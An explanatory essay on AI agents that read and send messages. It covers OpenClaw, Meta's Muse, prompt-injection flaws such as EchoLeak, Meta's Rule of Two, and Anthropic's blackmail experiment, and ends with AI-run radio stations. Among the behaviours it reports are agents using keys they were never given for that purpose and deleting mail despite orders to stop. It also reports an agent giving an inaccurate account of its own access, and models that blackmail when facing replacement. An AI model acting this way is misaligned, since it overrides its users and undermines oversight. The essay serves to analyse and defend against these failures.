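On the other reading, the assistant searched its owner's computer for a key and used it for a purpose he had not mentioned. It also sent a recording of his voice, possibly with his friends talking in the background, to a company he had not chosen for that job. He found out because he asked. The same five steps would look much worse if the key had belonged to an employer or the message had contained private medical information.

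To decide between these readings, we would need to know why Steinberger had stored the key and what he had told the assistant about using it. We would also need to know whether he would have agreed if the assistant had asked first, and whether it would have told him about the upload unprompted. His delight afterwards suggests that he would have agreed, but approval after a good result is weak evidence of permission. An assistant that learns only from such results could reasonably conclude that it may use any key it finds.

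It also matters who is harmed by an agent's actions. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had cancelled another person's place on a gym's waiting list to move its user up. The booking site did not check whether the agent was allowed to do this. That agent was also solving its user's problem, but it did so by taking a place from a stranger who had no say.

OpenClaw has since made the Marrakesh improvisation an official feature. According to OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2026), the software first looks for speech recognition programs on the user's computer. If it finds none that work, it can use stored keys to outside services, starting with OpenAI's. Users can turn this off in advance with a setting, but those who never read the documentation may still not know which company receives their recordings.

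The feature also affects other people in a group chat. An owner can set OpenClaw to respond in a group only when someone mentions it. If a member of that group posts a voice message with no text, OpenClaw transcribes the message to check for its name. Latif and colleagues' voice agents have the same difficulty with bystanders. The owner can switch off this check for particular Telegram groups, but the person speaking cannot.

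### Limits in words and limits in software

When Steinberger first put his bot on Discord, he had not yet built a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Instead, he told the bot to listen only to him, then watched strangers try to hack it. The model reads such an instruction as text along with everything else, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

Other owners were exposed to strangers' messages without knowing it. Until version 2026.1.8, released in January 2026, a bot could be open to anyone if its owner had not listed approved senders, according to Clawdbot's *docs* (2026). Some Telegram bots were easy to find, so a stranger might have been able to instruct an assistant on someone else's computer. The update blocked private messages from unknown senders by default on six messaging services. In the same month, according to the *docs*, the developers added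 a sandbox that could isolate each session. The project later announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make "skills" more secure. Skills are packages of instructions that users share to teach an assistant new tasks.

The project's success caused some of the trouble. In January Anthropic asked Steinberger to drop the name Clawdbot because it sounded too much like Claude. While he was renaming the project's accounts, strangers seized the old names, in one case within five seconds, and used them to distribute malware. Users could no longer trust the accounts they had known as official.

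A limit given only in words can fail, as a user named Summer Yue found in February when she asked OpenClaw to review her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to fit the model's context window, and the compression lost her instruction. OpenClaw began deleting email and kept going after Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it.

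OpenClaw already had a safeguard for this. Its changelog for 2 December lists "stop" among several words that abort the agent. Yue's messages included "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the software may have recognised the word only when it was sent alone. A permission that let the assistant read mail but not delete it would have protected her inbox without depending on the model's memory or the wording of her messages.

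Krause built several of his connections this way. His travel assistant sends reminders about check-out times, missing hotel bookings and boarding gates. A scheduled job collects booking confirmations from his email, using a read-only key from his mail provider. It reads only messages he has labelled "Travel", so it would never read an instruction planted in an unlabelled email. The job saves the details in a folder that the travel assistant can read but not change.

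He also wanted the assistant to find information in his private chats without being able to do anything destructive. He started with a read-only connection but found it worked poorly with Apple's iMessage, so he had Codex write a program that searches copies of the messages on his computer. Each night, a job saves useful facts from conversations he has replied to.

The mail provider enforces the first arrangement, so the assistant cannot send or delete mail with that key, whatever its instructions are. The second arrangement limits only one program, and an agent with an unrestricted command line could use others on the same computer. Read-only access also doesn't keep information private, which is a separate problem for assistants with access to messages. An assistant that can read Krause's chats and write to a Telegram group could pass on what it reads.

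### Moltbook, a forum for agents

The bot's messages to Krause in December had suggested that their two assistants talk to each other. Krause's bot could ask when Steinberger had last slept, and either bot could step in if the other failed. In late January 2026, while the project was briefly called Moltbot, a developer opened a public version of this idea called Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network where AI agents write the posts and replies. It gives a connected agent both a sensing channel, which brings in text from strangers' agents, and an output channel to a large audience.

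Screenshots of agents on Moltbook discussing consciousness and scheming against humans spread widely, and one reporter called Steinberger to ask about the end of the world. Unlike the fictional computers Colossus and Guardian, which soon switched to a language no human could read, the agents wrote in ordinary language. Anyone could read their posts, but not tell who was responsible for them.

Lex Fridman, who interviewed Steinberger, believes people prompted many of the posts in the famous screenshots, because a frightening post could bring an agent's owner attention on social media. Steinberger agrees that nobody knows how much the agents wrote independently. He attributes the variety of the posts to the personalities that owners had given their agents, and calls the result "the finest slop". Willison told the New York Times that most of it was "complete slop". He thinks agents could produce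 such conversations without anyone asking for them, because language models learn from a lot of science fiction, and when one agent writes about whether it is conscious, others continue the scene. He also thinks some owners told their agents to post misleading material.

Each of these explanations can be true of some posts, and you can rarely tell which applies from a post's text. The owner's instructions to the agent would be much better evidence, but those are private. Even a post that no human requested would not show that the agent had a plan. The agent's later actions with its other tools would be more informative.

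In a more practical Moltbook post, a bot explained how it had built a way to control an Android phone at its owner's request. Other agents could read the explanation, so the channel could spread to assistants whose owners had not asked for it. The forum was also insecure. Steinberger played this down, saying the worst outcome was someone else posting nonsense under an agent's name, but Fridman pointed out that it could leak the keys to other services.

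The same doubt about authorship arose outside the forum. In February, an agent that appeared to run on OpenClaw submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison found it plausible that the agent had done this on its own, but noted that its owner could easily have told it to. Either way, the agent attacked a bystander's reputation through an account and a blog that someone had given it. The agent later posted an apology, and its anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh.

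### OpenClaw after a year

By mid-February 2026, about 600 people had contributed to OpenClaw's code. Steinberger joined OpenAI that month, and Sam Altman announced that the project would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation is now a non-profit with a full-time team. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw claimed that 4.5 million new "claws", its name for the assistants, were appearing every week.

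In April, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the developers let a voice model on a live phone call consult the full agent, so a spoken conversation can now draw on the agent's other tools. In May they added a meeting-notes extension that can start capturing automatically, with Discord voice chats as its first live source. Version 2.0 followed in September, with easier installation and changes to memory, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

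The security firm Trail of Bits audited the software under an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. It rated two as high severity and none as critical, and the developers have fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own report. Some flaws arose between steps, where a restriction on the first part of a request did not always carry over to later parts, and the action OpenClaw took could differ from the one it had checked. The auditors recommended checking permissions throughout long tasks, so that withdrawing access takes effect while the agent is still working.

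Such fixes make permissions more reliable but do not reduce how much one assistant can reach. In TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, a security specialist argues that OpenClaw pools access to email, documents and accounts that organisations used to protect separately. Someone who manipulates the assistant may then be able to use all of them.

Wirken, a rival program released in November, tries to break up the combination. It keeps keys in an encrypted vault and supplies them only where a connection needs them, so the agent never handles them. It also runs commands in a temporary container with no network access. With these restrictions, the assistant in Marrakesh could have identified the audio file but could not have used its commands to send the file to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Wirken* (2026) notes that separate tool servers can still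 make their own connections, and that one person's approval in a shared chat can cover everyone there until it expires.

At work, Steinberger's agents now have to justify actions such as sending files. They do so to a "guardian" agent, which can refuse, he told the Austrian magazine trend in *Chancen der KI*. He says that agents often withdraw a request or find a simpler way when they have to explain it. The guardian is also an AI model and can make mistakes, but it would at least have asked about the OpenAI key before the recording left his computer. He still gives his private agents a lot of freedom.

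## Assistants that read and send messages for their users

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's new AI agent Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings because he wanted to sell a keyboard without bargaining. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and acts through the apps its user connects. Within a day, a buyer Robb knew nothing about turned up outside his home late at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

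Muse had accepted the buyer's low offer, sent him Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the visit from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* recounts that Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

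### What Robb had allowed

Robb at first said he had not approved any of this. When he went through the records with Meta's team, he found that Muse had requested one-time or permanent permission to message interested buyers, and that he had chosen "Allow Always".

| What Muse did | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| Gave the buyer Robb's address | The "Allow Always" grant, and a reply template in which Robb had entered his pickup address |
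| Accepted the offer | Apparently the same grant, since an acceptance is also a message |
| Told the buyer that Robb was there | Apparently the same grant, and an automatic reply that did not check where Robb was |
| Suggested a price $100 below Robb's minimum for another item | Nothing. Meta acknowledged an error |

Robb had agreed to let Muse send messages, but he still expected it to check with him before sharing his address or closing a deal. A message can do either, and it can also contain a false statement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about companies, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

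Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules. According to Robb, the company also promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers. Both responses are consistent with a system that worked as designed. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions and outgoing information against the user's permissions. That agent would probably have allowed the messages to the keyboard buyer, because Robb's permission covered them. Meta also requires approval for every purchase, but that rule would not have applied to Robb, who was selling.

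The buyer, who had agreed to deal with Robb, not an AI agent, could not reliably tell which messages came from software. Robb has suggested labelling those the agent sent "Sent By Muse". The two men made up, and the buyer later bought something else from Robb.

Robb learned about the visit from Muse, and an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. In the same month, the journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read messages on his Mac without permission. When he asked how, Muse answered that it was syncing the device's notifications. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta replied that Muse can read messages only after the user has turned on two separate settings, and that Muse's explanation was inaccurate. The dispute is unresolved, but if Meta is right, its own suggestion that users ask Muse what it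 can access is poor advice. A log, which Muse keeps, would be better evidence, as it would have been for OpenClaw's account of the voice message in Marrakesh.

### Why reading and sending are riskier together

Muse could give away the address because it had access to something private and could also write to a stranger. An assistant that reads from *r* sources and sends to *s* destinations has

r × s

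possible routes for a leak, since information from any source could go to any destination. Suppose an assistant can read a mailbox, a calendar and a folder of documents, and can send email and Marketplace messages. It has 3 × 2 = 6 routes. If the user also connects a group chat for sending, the total rises to nine. The user has approved one new connection and opened three new routes, one from each source.

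A settings page usually lists connections, so it understates how quickly the routes from sources to destinations multiply. Ten sources and ten destinations take up 20 lines on the page but create 100 routes. There are no routes without both a source and a destination, so an assistant that can only read, or one that can send but has no access to private information, is much easier to make safe.

The count is a rough guide because it treats a shopping list sent to a spouse the same as a tax return sent to a stranger, and it doesn't show how likely any leak is. Robb's address needed only one route to leak. A developer can also block particular pairs, for instance by letting calendar entries go out only by email.

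Disconnecting a source does not necessarily reduce *r*. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that a user can withdraw an agent's access, but there is "no taking back" data the agent has already seen. If the assistant has stored facts from the mailbox in its memory, that memory is still a source. Some of those facts will be about other people. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to that.

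### Instructions hidden in the mail

The keyboard buyer was an ordinary customer, but a dishonest one could have written a message asking the assistant to look up something private and include it in the reply. This attack is called prompt injection. Mail assistants are especially exposed to it because anyone who knows the address can send text to the model.

The attack works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which of them it should obey. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call the attack indirect when someone plants the instructions in a page or document that the agent later retrieves. The attacker then needs no access to the agent.

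Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone enters into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by enforcing a strict format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that natural language has no such format to enforce, because there are endless ways to phrase a request.

Companies sell filters that look for planted instructions, and often claim that these catch 95% of attacks. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 differently worded emails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past the filter.

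### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison therefore advises users not to give an agent what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the stranger. He lists demonstrations of this attack on more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the channel that could send the data out. They cannot make such fixes for users who combine the three elements themselves, for example by connecting tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol.

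A mailbox supplies two parts of the trifecta because it holds private messages and accepts new ones from anybody. It also puts the assistant's other sources at risk, because an emailed instruction can direct the assistant to the calendar or the documents even if no outsider can write to either.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session, meaning one continuous stretch of work with a single context. Meta labels the properties A, B and C and applies them to a hypothetical mail assistant:

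| Property | In a mail assistant | How to remove it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: processes untrustworthy input | Reads mail from anyone | Read only mail from trusted senders | Help with new contacts |
| B: has access to private data or sensitive systems | Reads the existing inbox | Run it in a test environment | Nearly everything |
| C: changes things or communicates externally | Sends replies | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Speed |

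An assistant that looks up Ana's address and tells her its user is late can access private data and send messages, but it acts only on text from the user. If the user instead asks it to answer Ana's latest email, it also has to read text someone else wrote. Ana may be a trusted sender, but if she has forwarded a stranger's message, the assistant will also read any instructions planted in it.

Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it also includes changing things. Deleting the inbox leaks nothing, but under the Rule of Two an assistant that can do it still has property C. Meta's claim that an injected instruction has no meaningful impact on an agent without B is less convincing, because an agent that can post in public could still send out spam for an attacker. Meta mentions spam among the problems the rule does not cover.

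The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, whereas Kim and colleagues treat the trustworthiness of inputs, the sensitivity of accessible data and the range of actions as scales. An agent that reads only three named websites is less exposed to untrusted input than one that reads the whole web, and designers can often limit a property they can't remove.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

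In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

An attack would have begun with an outsider sending an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot would have retrieved the email along with internal files, and the instructions would have caused it to include private information in its answer. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it would have automatically sent a request carrying that information to the outsider's server. The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards.

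Copilot could not send email on its own, but its display was an output channel. A list of its tools would have missed this channel, much as the parts list for Bird and Layzell's circuit omitted the aerial formed by its copper tracks. Someone who counted only Copilot's sending tools would have found *s* = 0 and concluded that it had no routes for a leak. A designer might likewise have decided that it had properties A and B but not C, and so satisfied the Rule of Two. Meta's rule can cover such a case if designers apply it to every outgoing request. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may not visit web addresses that it has constructed itself.

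Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The public announcement followed on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

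Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although the data left Copilot only in a research demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a malicious email also led the assistant to collect inbox data, but the user had to click a link before the data left. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July. EchoLeak required no click, so a cautious employee no longer had that last chance to stop the leak.

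A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

Reddy and Gujral recommend preventing similar flaws by keeping outsiders' text apart from internal documents and giving the assistant no more access than it needs. One way to separate the text is to mark it as external and tell the model not to follow any instructions it contains, but this still relies on the model to comply. A stricter approach keeps outside mail away from internal files altogether, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email that is relevant to the employee's question.

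### Jobs that need all three properties

Meta suggests using Muse for jobs such as chasing a refund. The assistant has to read the retailer's emails (A), look up the order and perhaps a bank account (B), and send replies (C). Under Meta's own rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session, which makes part of the job safer. The assistant could first read the retailer's returns policy on the web, without access to private data. The surrounding program would then turn off outgoing communication, open the order records and have the assistant draft a claim. An instruction planted on the web page might still distort the draft, but the assistant could not send it anywhere. The user would read the claim, remove a card number it didn't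 need, and send it.

This is manageable for a refund that takes five emails, but an assistant that handles 60 messages a day would need 60 approvals, and people stop reading what they approve. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives acknowledged this problem when they launched Muse, and designed it to carry out previously authorised, lower-risk tasks without asking. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026) found that Muse's default permission settings for websites and connected apps both start on the less strict choice. Users may answer more carefully when they are asked less often, but Robb's "Allow Always" shows what can happen in conversations where the assistant doesn't ask.

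Another option is to restrict who the assistant can message. If it can reply only to the retailer, a planted instruction cannot make it send the order history to someone else. This would not have helped Robb, whose address went to the person Muse was supposed to answer. Meta's rule does not cover such cases, because it addresses prompt injection and leaves out agents' ordinary mistakes and excessive privileges. A check on the message's content, such as asking before any home address is sent, would have worked in either situation.

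The Rule of Two is hardest to apply to jobs that run in the background, where nobody is available to approve actions. Meta conceded in 2025 that these jobs do not fit the rule well, and said it would study whether oversight agents could give the approval. Muse's security agent appears to be a step in that direction. An oversight agent may have to read text that an attacker wrote, so it could be misled too. The rule helps to recognise when an assistant needs supervision, but it doesn't make the supervision reliable.

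### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In EchoLeak, an outsider supplied the harmful instruction. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether a model would misuse an email account when nobody had told it to.

TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed AI models in a simulated company and gave them control of an email account. In some versions, they had the company change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, according to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). The model could also face being taken offline and replaced. In the blackmail scenario, it had information about an affair that it could threaten to expose.

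Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Fortune, 2025). In another scenario, models could pass confidential files to a competitor. In a deliberately extreme scenario, they could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These percentages measure behaviour in one constructed story and are weak evidence of how often a deployed assistant would blackmail anyone. Few inboxes contain both a plan to replace the assistant and a secret it could use to threaten someone. A model that finds both may continue the plot they suggest. Anthropic's later explanation partly supports this reading. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving.

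The artificial design is a weaker objection to the finding that models could behave this way at all. The researchers ran a stress test to see whether models could do this, not to estimate how often they would in ordinary use. The results also came from five developers' models, so a fault in one company's training cannot explain them. And if an agent sends a threat from a real account, the threat reaches its recipient even if the agent was imitating a story.

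### Later models on the same tests

According to heise online, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning no blackmail. How reassuring this is depends partly on how the models were trained. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas, and Anthropic had trained some models on similar ones. Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that this training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

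Anthropic got the same improvement on its tests with "difficult advice" examples, which do not put the AI itself in the dilemma. This took about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader alignment assessment. Because the examples were much less like the tests, the improvement is better evidence of a general change in behaviour.

Outside researchers have also found less misbehaviour on the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage tests to see whether structuring a model's reasoning in a particular way would reduce harm. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. With the new reasoning method, most of the blackmail responses hit a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The models did too little harm to show whether the method reduces it, and the paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios. Anthropic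 has since looked for failures in other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf.

### What the email account added

The email account made the blackmail possible. It could give the model something to threaten with, and it let the model send the threat. Without an account, the model could still have written the threat but, like the assistant that lost its mail tool, could not have sent it.

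The model's disposition determined whether it used the email account for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs and its successors in none, even though they faced the same kind of test, so access to email does not explain the difference. Anthropic attributes the change to training. Such training would have done little for Copilot's users or for Robb, because neither assistant was pursuing a goal against the people it worked for. Copilot followed a stranger's text while answering a routine question, and Muse answered a customer.

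These rates all describe models with an email account, so they don't measure how much safer the same models would be if they could read mail but needed approval to send it. A person who read the draft would at least see the threat before it reached its target.

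## Four radio stations run by AI models

A radio station sends the same words to everyone tuned in, whether or not anyone answers, whereas Muse's messages about the keyboard went to one buyer, who could answer them. In December 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run real businesses, gave four AI models an internet radio station each. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 13 May 2026) describes the results. The models played music and talked between songs, unlike the fictional Colossus, which used its worldwide broadcast to give orders. Hardly anyone listened for the first five months.

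### The set-up

Each agent started with $20, enough to buy a few songs, and the same instructions to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The prompt also included the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

The agents bought music, planned shows and wrote the talk between songs. Software turned their scripts into speech, and nobody had to approve the words before they aired. The agents could also search the web for news, read and answer posts on X, take phone calls, track their money and check how many people were listening.

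The stations appear to have been running for about five months when Andon Labs wrote about them. Andon Labs says half a year, but it dates the start of the Gemini station to 10 December. Business Insider also reports five months, in an extract on the radio hobbyist blog SWLing Post (2026).

Andon changed the models on at least three stations during that time. The Gemini station used Gemini 3 Pro for a week, Gemini 3 Flash until 28 April, and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the Claude station ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, until Opus 4.7 replaced it in April, and the Grok station switched to Grok 4.3 in May. Most of the episodes that made the stations famous therefore came from models that Andon had replaced by the time it published its post.

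### What each station broadcast

**Gemini's Backlink Broadcast** was arguably the best of the four stations in its first week, according to Andon. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden. After 96 hours it began pairing mass deaths with pop songs. One script gave the wind speed and storm surge of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and led straight into the dance hit "Timber" with its line "It's going down". The pairing was deliberate, since the model's written reasoning explained the link between the disaster and the lyric.

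After Gemini 3 Flash took over on 17 December, the station began using corporate jargon. The phrase "Stay in the manifest" first aired on 6 January. By 10 January the station was broadcasting it 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times, or about once every six minutes. The Decoder reports that the phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days. The station also called its listeners "biological processors" and described two failed payments as a "digital blockade". But it found the only real sponsor reported in Andon's May account, a startup that paid $45 for a month of advertising.

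**Grok and Roll Radio** often failed to produce intelligible speech. The model's working notes and mathematical formatting code leaked into its broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". For 84 days the station repeated the same weather message about every three minutes, which would come to some 40,000 broadcasts. Grok also announced nonexistent sponsorships from "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors". After the switch to Grok 4.3, only about 3% of the model's 5,404 messages contained any speech, though Andon thought that speech sounded more human than before.

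GPT's station, OpenAIR, caused the least trouble. It broadcast slow, literary prose and named the producers and release years of the records it played. It mentioned real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Andon found that distinct words made up 35% of all the words OpenAIR used, well above the other stations. That ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a station that talks less can score higher with the same vocabulary.

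**Claude's Thinking Frequencies** fixated on one political cause after a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January. The station named her, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also appealed to federal agents to choose the right side, according to Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio*. Andon called the choice of event "probably arbitrary" and thought different news would have led to a similar fixation.

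The station also talked at length about unions, strikes and its own working conditions. On 4 March it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to real immigration charities. Andon's software sent automated messages encouraging the model to keep the show going, but the model treated them as coming from an authority, and its replies grew more defiant. The prompt may have contributed to this, because Andon had used it to tell the model to develop a personality and broadcast forever, and the human writing that models are trained on includes a great deal about people whose work never ends.

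### Andon's observations and the headlines

O'Brien, in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone*, wrote that all four stations failed and that Claude "tried to incite a revolution". But Andon recorded Claude criticizing the government, playing protest music and appealing to federal agents, which a human host with strong opinions might also do. O'Brien also wrote that Gemini "cheerfully" recounted tragedies. Gemini's cyclone script is terse, and most of the cheerfulness comes from the song that followed.

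The claim that all four stations failed is fair if it refers to profit. Barrett Media (2026), a trade publication, puts their combined revenue at a few hundred dollars. But Andon presented the GPT station's broadcasts as an example of AI radio when nothing goes wrong. Some coverage also confused which model was running a station at a given time. The Decoder credits the Gemini station's good first week to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not take over until the end of April.

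Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that nobody could draw general conclusions about the models from this experiment alone, according to Watson's *«Unerträglich»: Das passiert, wenn KI einen Radiosender übernimmt*.

### After the audience arrived

Andon opened the stations to the public on 14 May and published an update on 7 July. The details here are second-hand because they come from Shimabukuro (2026), who summarised the update in an article written with ChatGPT's help. The last column divides the listening hours by the roughly 1,300 hours between the opening and the update.

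| Station | Listening hours | Revenue | Average audience at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 9 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 7 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 3 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 2 |

Thousands of people tried the stations, but the four together typically had about 21 listeners at a time. Andon noticed that Claude acknowledged individual listeners, which could explain its lead. Curiosity could also explain it, since the press had just made Claude the most famous of the four. The agents could have bought advertising, written software or emailed potential sponsors, but they spent most of their income on more songs.

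Some of the new listeners tried to manipulate the stations. One paid Grok's station a dollar, and it treated the payer as a major sponsor, mentioning them on air 131 times. Others persuaded Gemini's station to change languages, and in one episode it broadcast a Nazi marching song and then apologised. Meta's Rule of Two is mainly about agents that hold private data or control sensitive systems. Gemini's station could broadcast the song without doing either, because it took requests from strangers and could put the result on air. Andon later paused Grok's station because its output had become so poor.

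### What is different about broadcasting

Broadcasting to a large audience takes no more effort than broadcasting to a small one. A chatbot that gives a user a false account of a shooting misleads one person, but a station with 100,000 listeners could mislead all of them before anyone checks. Andon's stations could broadcast false accounts too, but their audiences were small, so their mistakes did little damage.

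Broadcasting also continues when nobody responds. A person who gets a strange email may ask what it means, and the keyboard buyer sent messages when nobody came to the door, but Gemini's station could repeat its catchphrase for weeks without a complaint. Its listener statistics gave little warning because it had almost no listeners to lose. Once the public started listening, the stations got plenty of responses, but some came from people who wanted to make the output worse.

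Andon also skipped the editor's check that a scripted programme normally gets before it airs. Shimabukuro contrasts its stations with Odelia, a synthetic host on Radio Tel Aviv. Gemini drafts Odelia's scripts, but a person edits them before software produces the voice, and according to the station, she did not miss a show in six months. An editor would easily have caught Grok's leaked notes. Human editing works for a two-hour weekday show but is much harder at a larger scale. Indicator describes a network of AI-generated podcasts that publishes 11,000 episodes a day. If an editor spent five minutes on each, checking one day's output would take more than 900 hours.

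The fourth difference is that a station's past output can shape what it broadcasts next. A language model tends to continue the patterns in the text it receives. In a chat, the user's messages interrupt those patterns. A station with no audience gets few interruptions, so if the program feeds the station's earlier scripts back to the model, most of what the model reads may be its own writing.

A simple model shows how a catchphrase could take over. Let *s* be the share of recent scripts that contain the phrase, and *f*(*s*) the probability that the model uses it in the next one. The share rises as long as

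f(s) > s

If the phrase is in 20% of recent scripts and the model uses it 30% of the time, the share climbs towards 30%. The model may then use it even more often, and the growth stops only where *f*(*s*) = *s*, when the model uses the phrase as often as it appears in recent scripts. For Gemini's station that point would have been near 99%. The daily counts fit this account, since the phrase spread faster once it was common. Its use rose by about 80 a day in the first four days and by about 150 in the next four. But the jargon began when Andon changed the model, so feedback was probably not the only cause. Grok's weather message could also have come from a fault in the surrounding program. Repetition is also not unique to AI. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations* complained that stations looping the same 500 songs for decades had replaced local human DJs in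 the 1990s.

### A commercial station with a human co-host

Coyotec, an AI host on the Los Angeles station José 97.5 FM, also talks about immigration raids, but the station's owner wanted it to. CzechCrunch's *„Nemám co ztratit.“ Americký AI moderátor nadává, radí proti imigrační policii* explains that managers at the owner, Entravision, wanted their hosts to defend immigrants in 2025 but feared that speaking out would endanger them; an AI host can't be arrested or deported. Coyotec's live replies come from a Claude Haiku model, the same family that ran Andon's station through the winter. Similar political talk can therefore result from unplanned drift at one station and company policy at another, and a listener could not tell which from the words alone.

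Coyotec shares its weekday show with a human, Geraldine Guzman, who never knows what it will say and sometimes has to tell it to stop swearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An AI radio DJ has shot to stardom in L.A* (2026). She can't take back what it says on air, but she can respond immediately and change the subject. The station also repeatedly tells listeners that Coyotec is an AI. They may need the reminder, since Radio Online's *Study* reports that 1,326 weekly radio listeners in a blind test rated AI and human voiceovers almost equally for professionalism and authenticity.

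The show is popular. Entravision published ratings showing 21.6% more Hispanic listeners in Los Angeles in September 2026 than in August. One month's change is weak evidence that Coyotec caused the growth, but far more people hear Coyotec's mistakes than ever heard Andon's.

### What a controlled version would need

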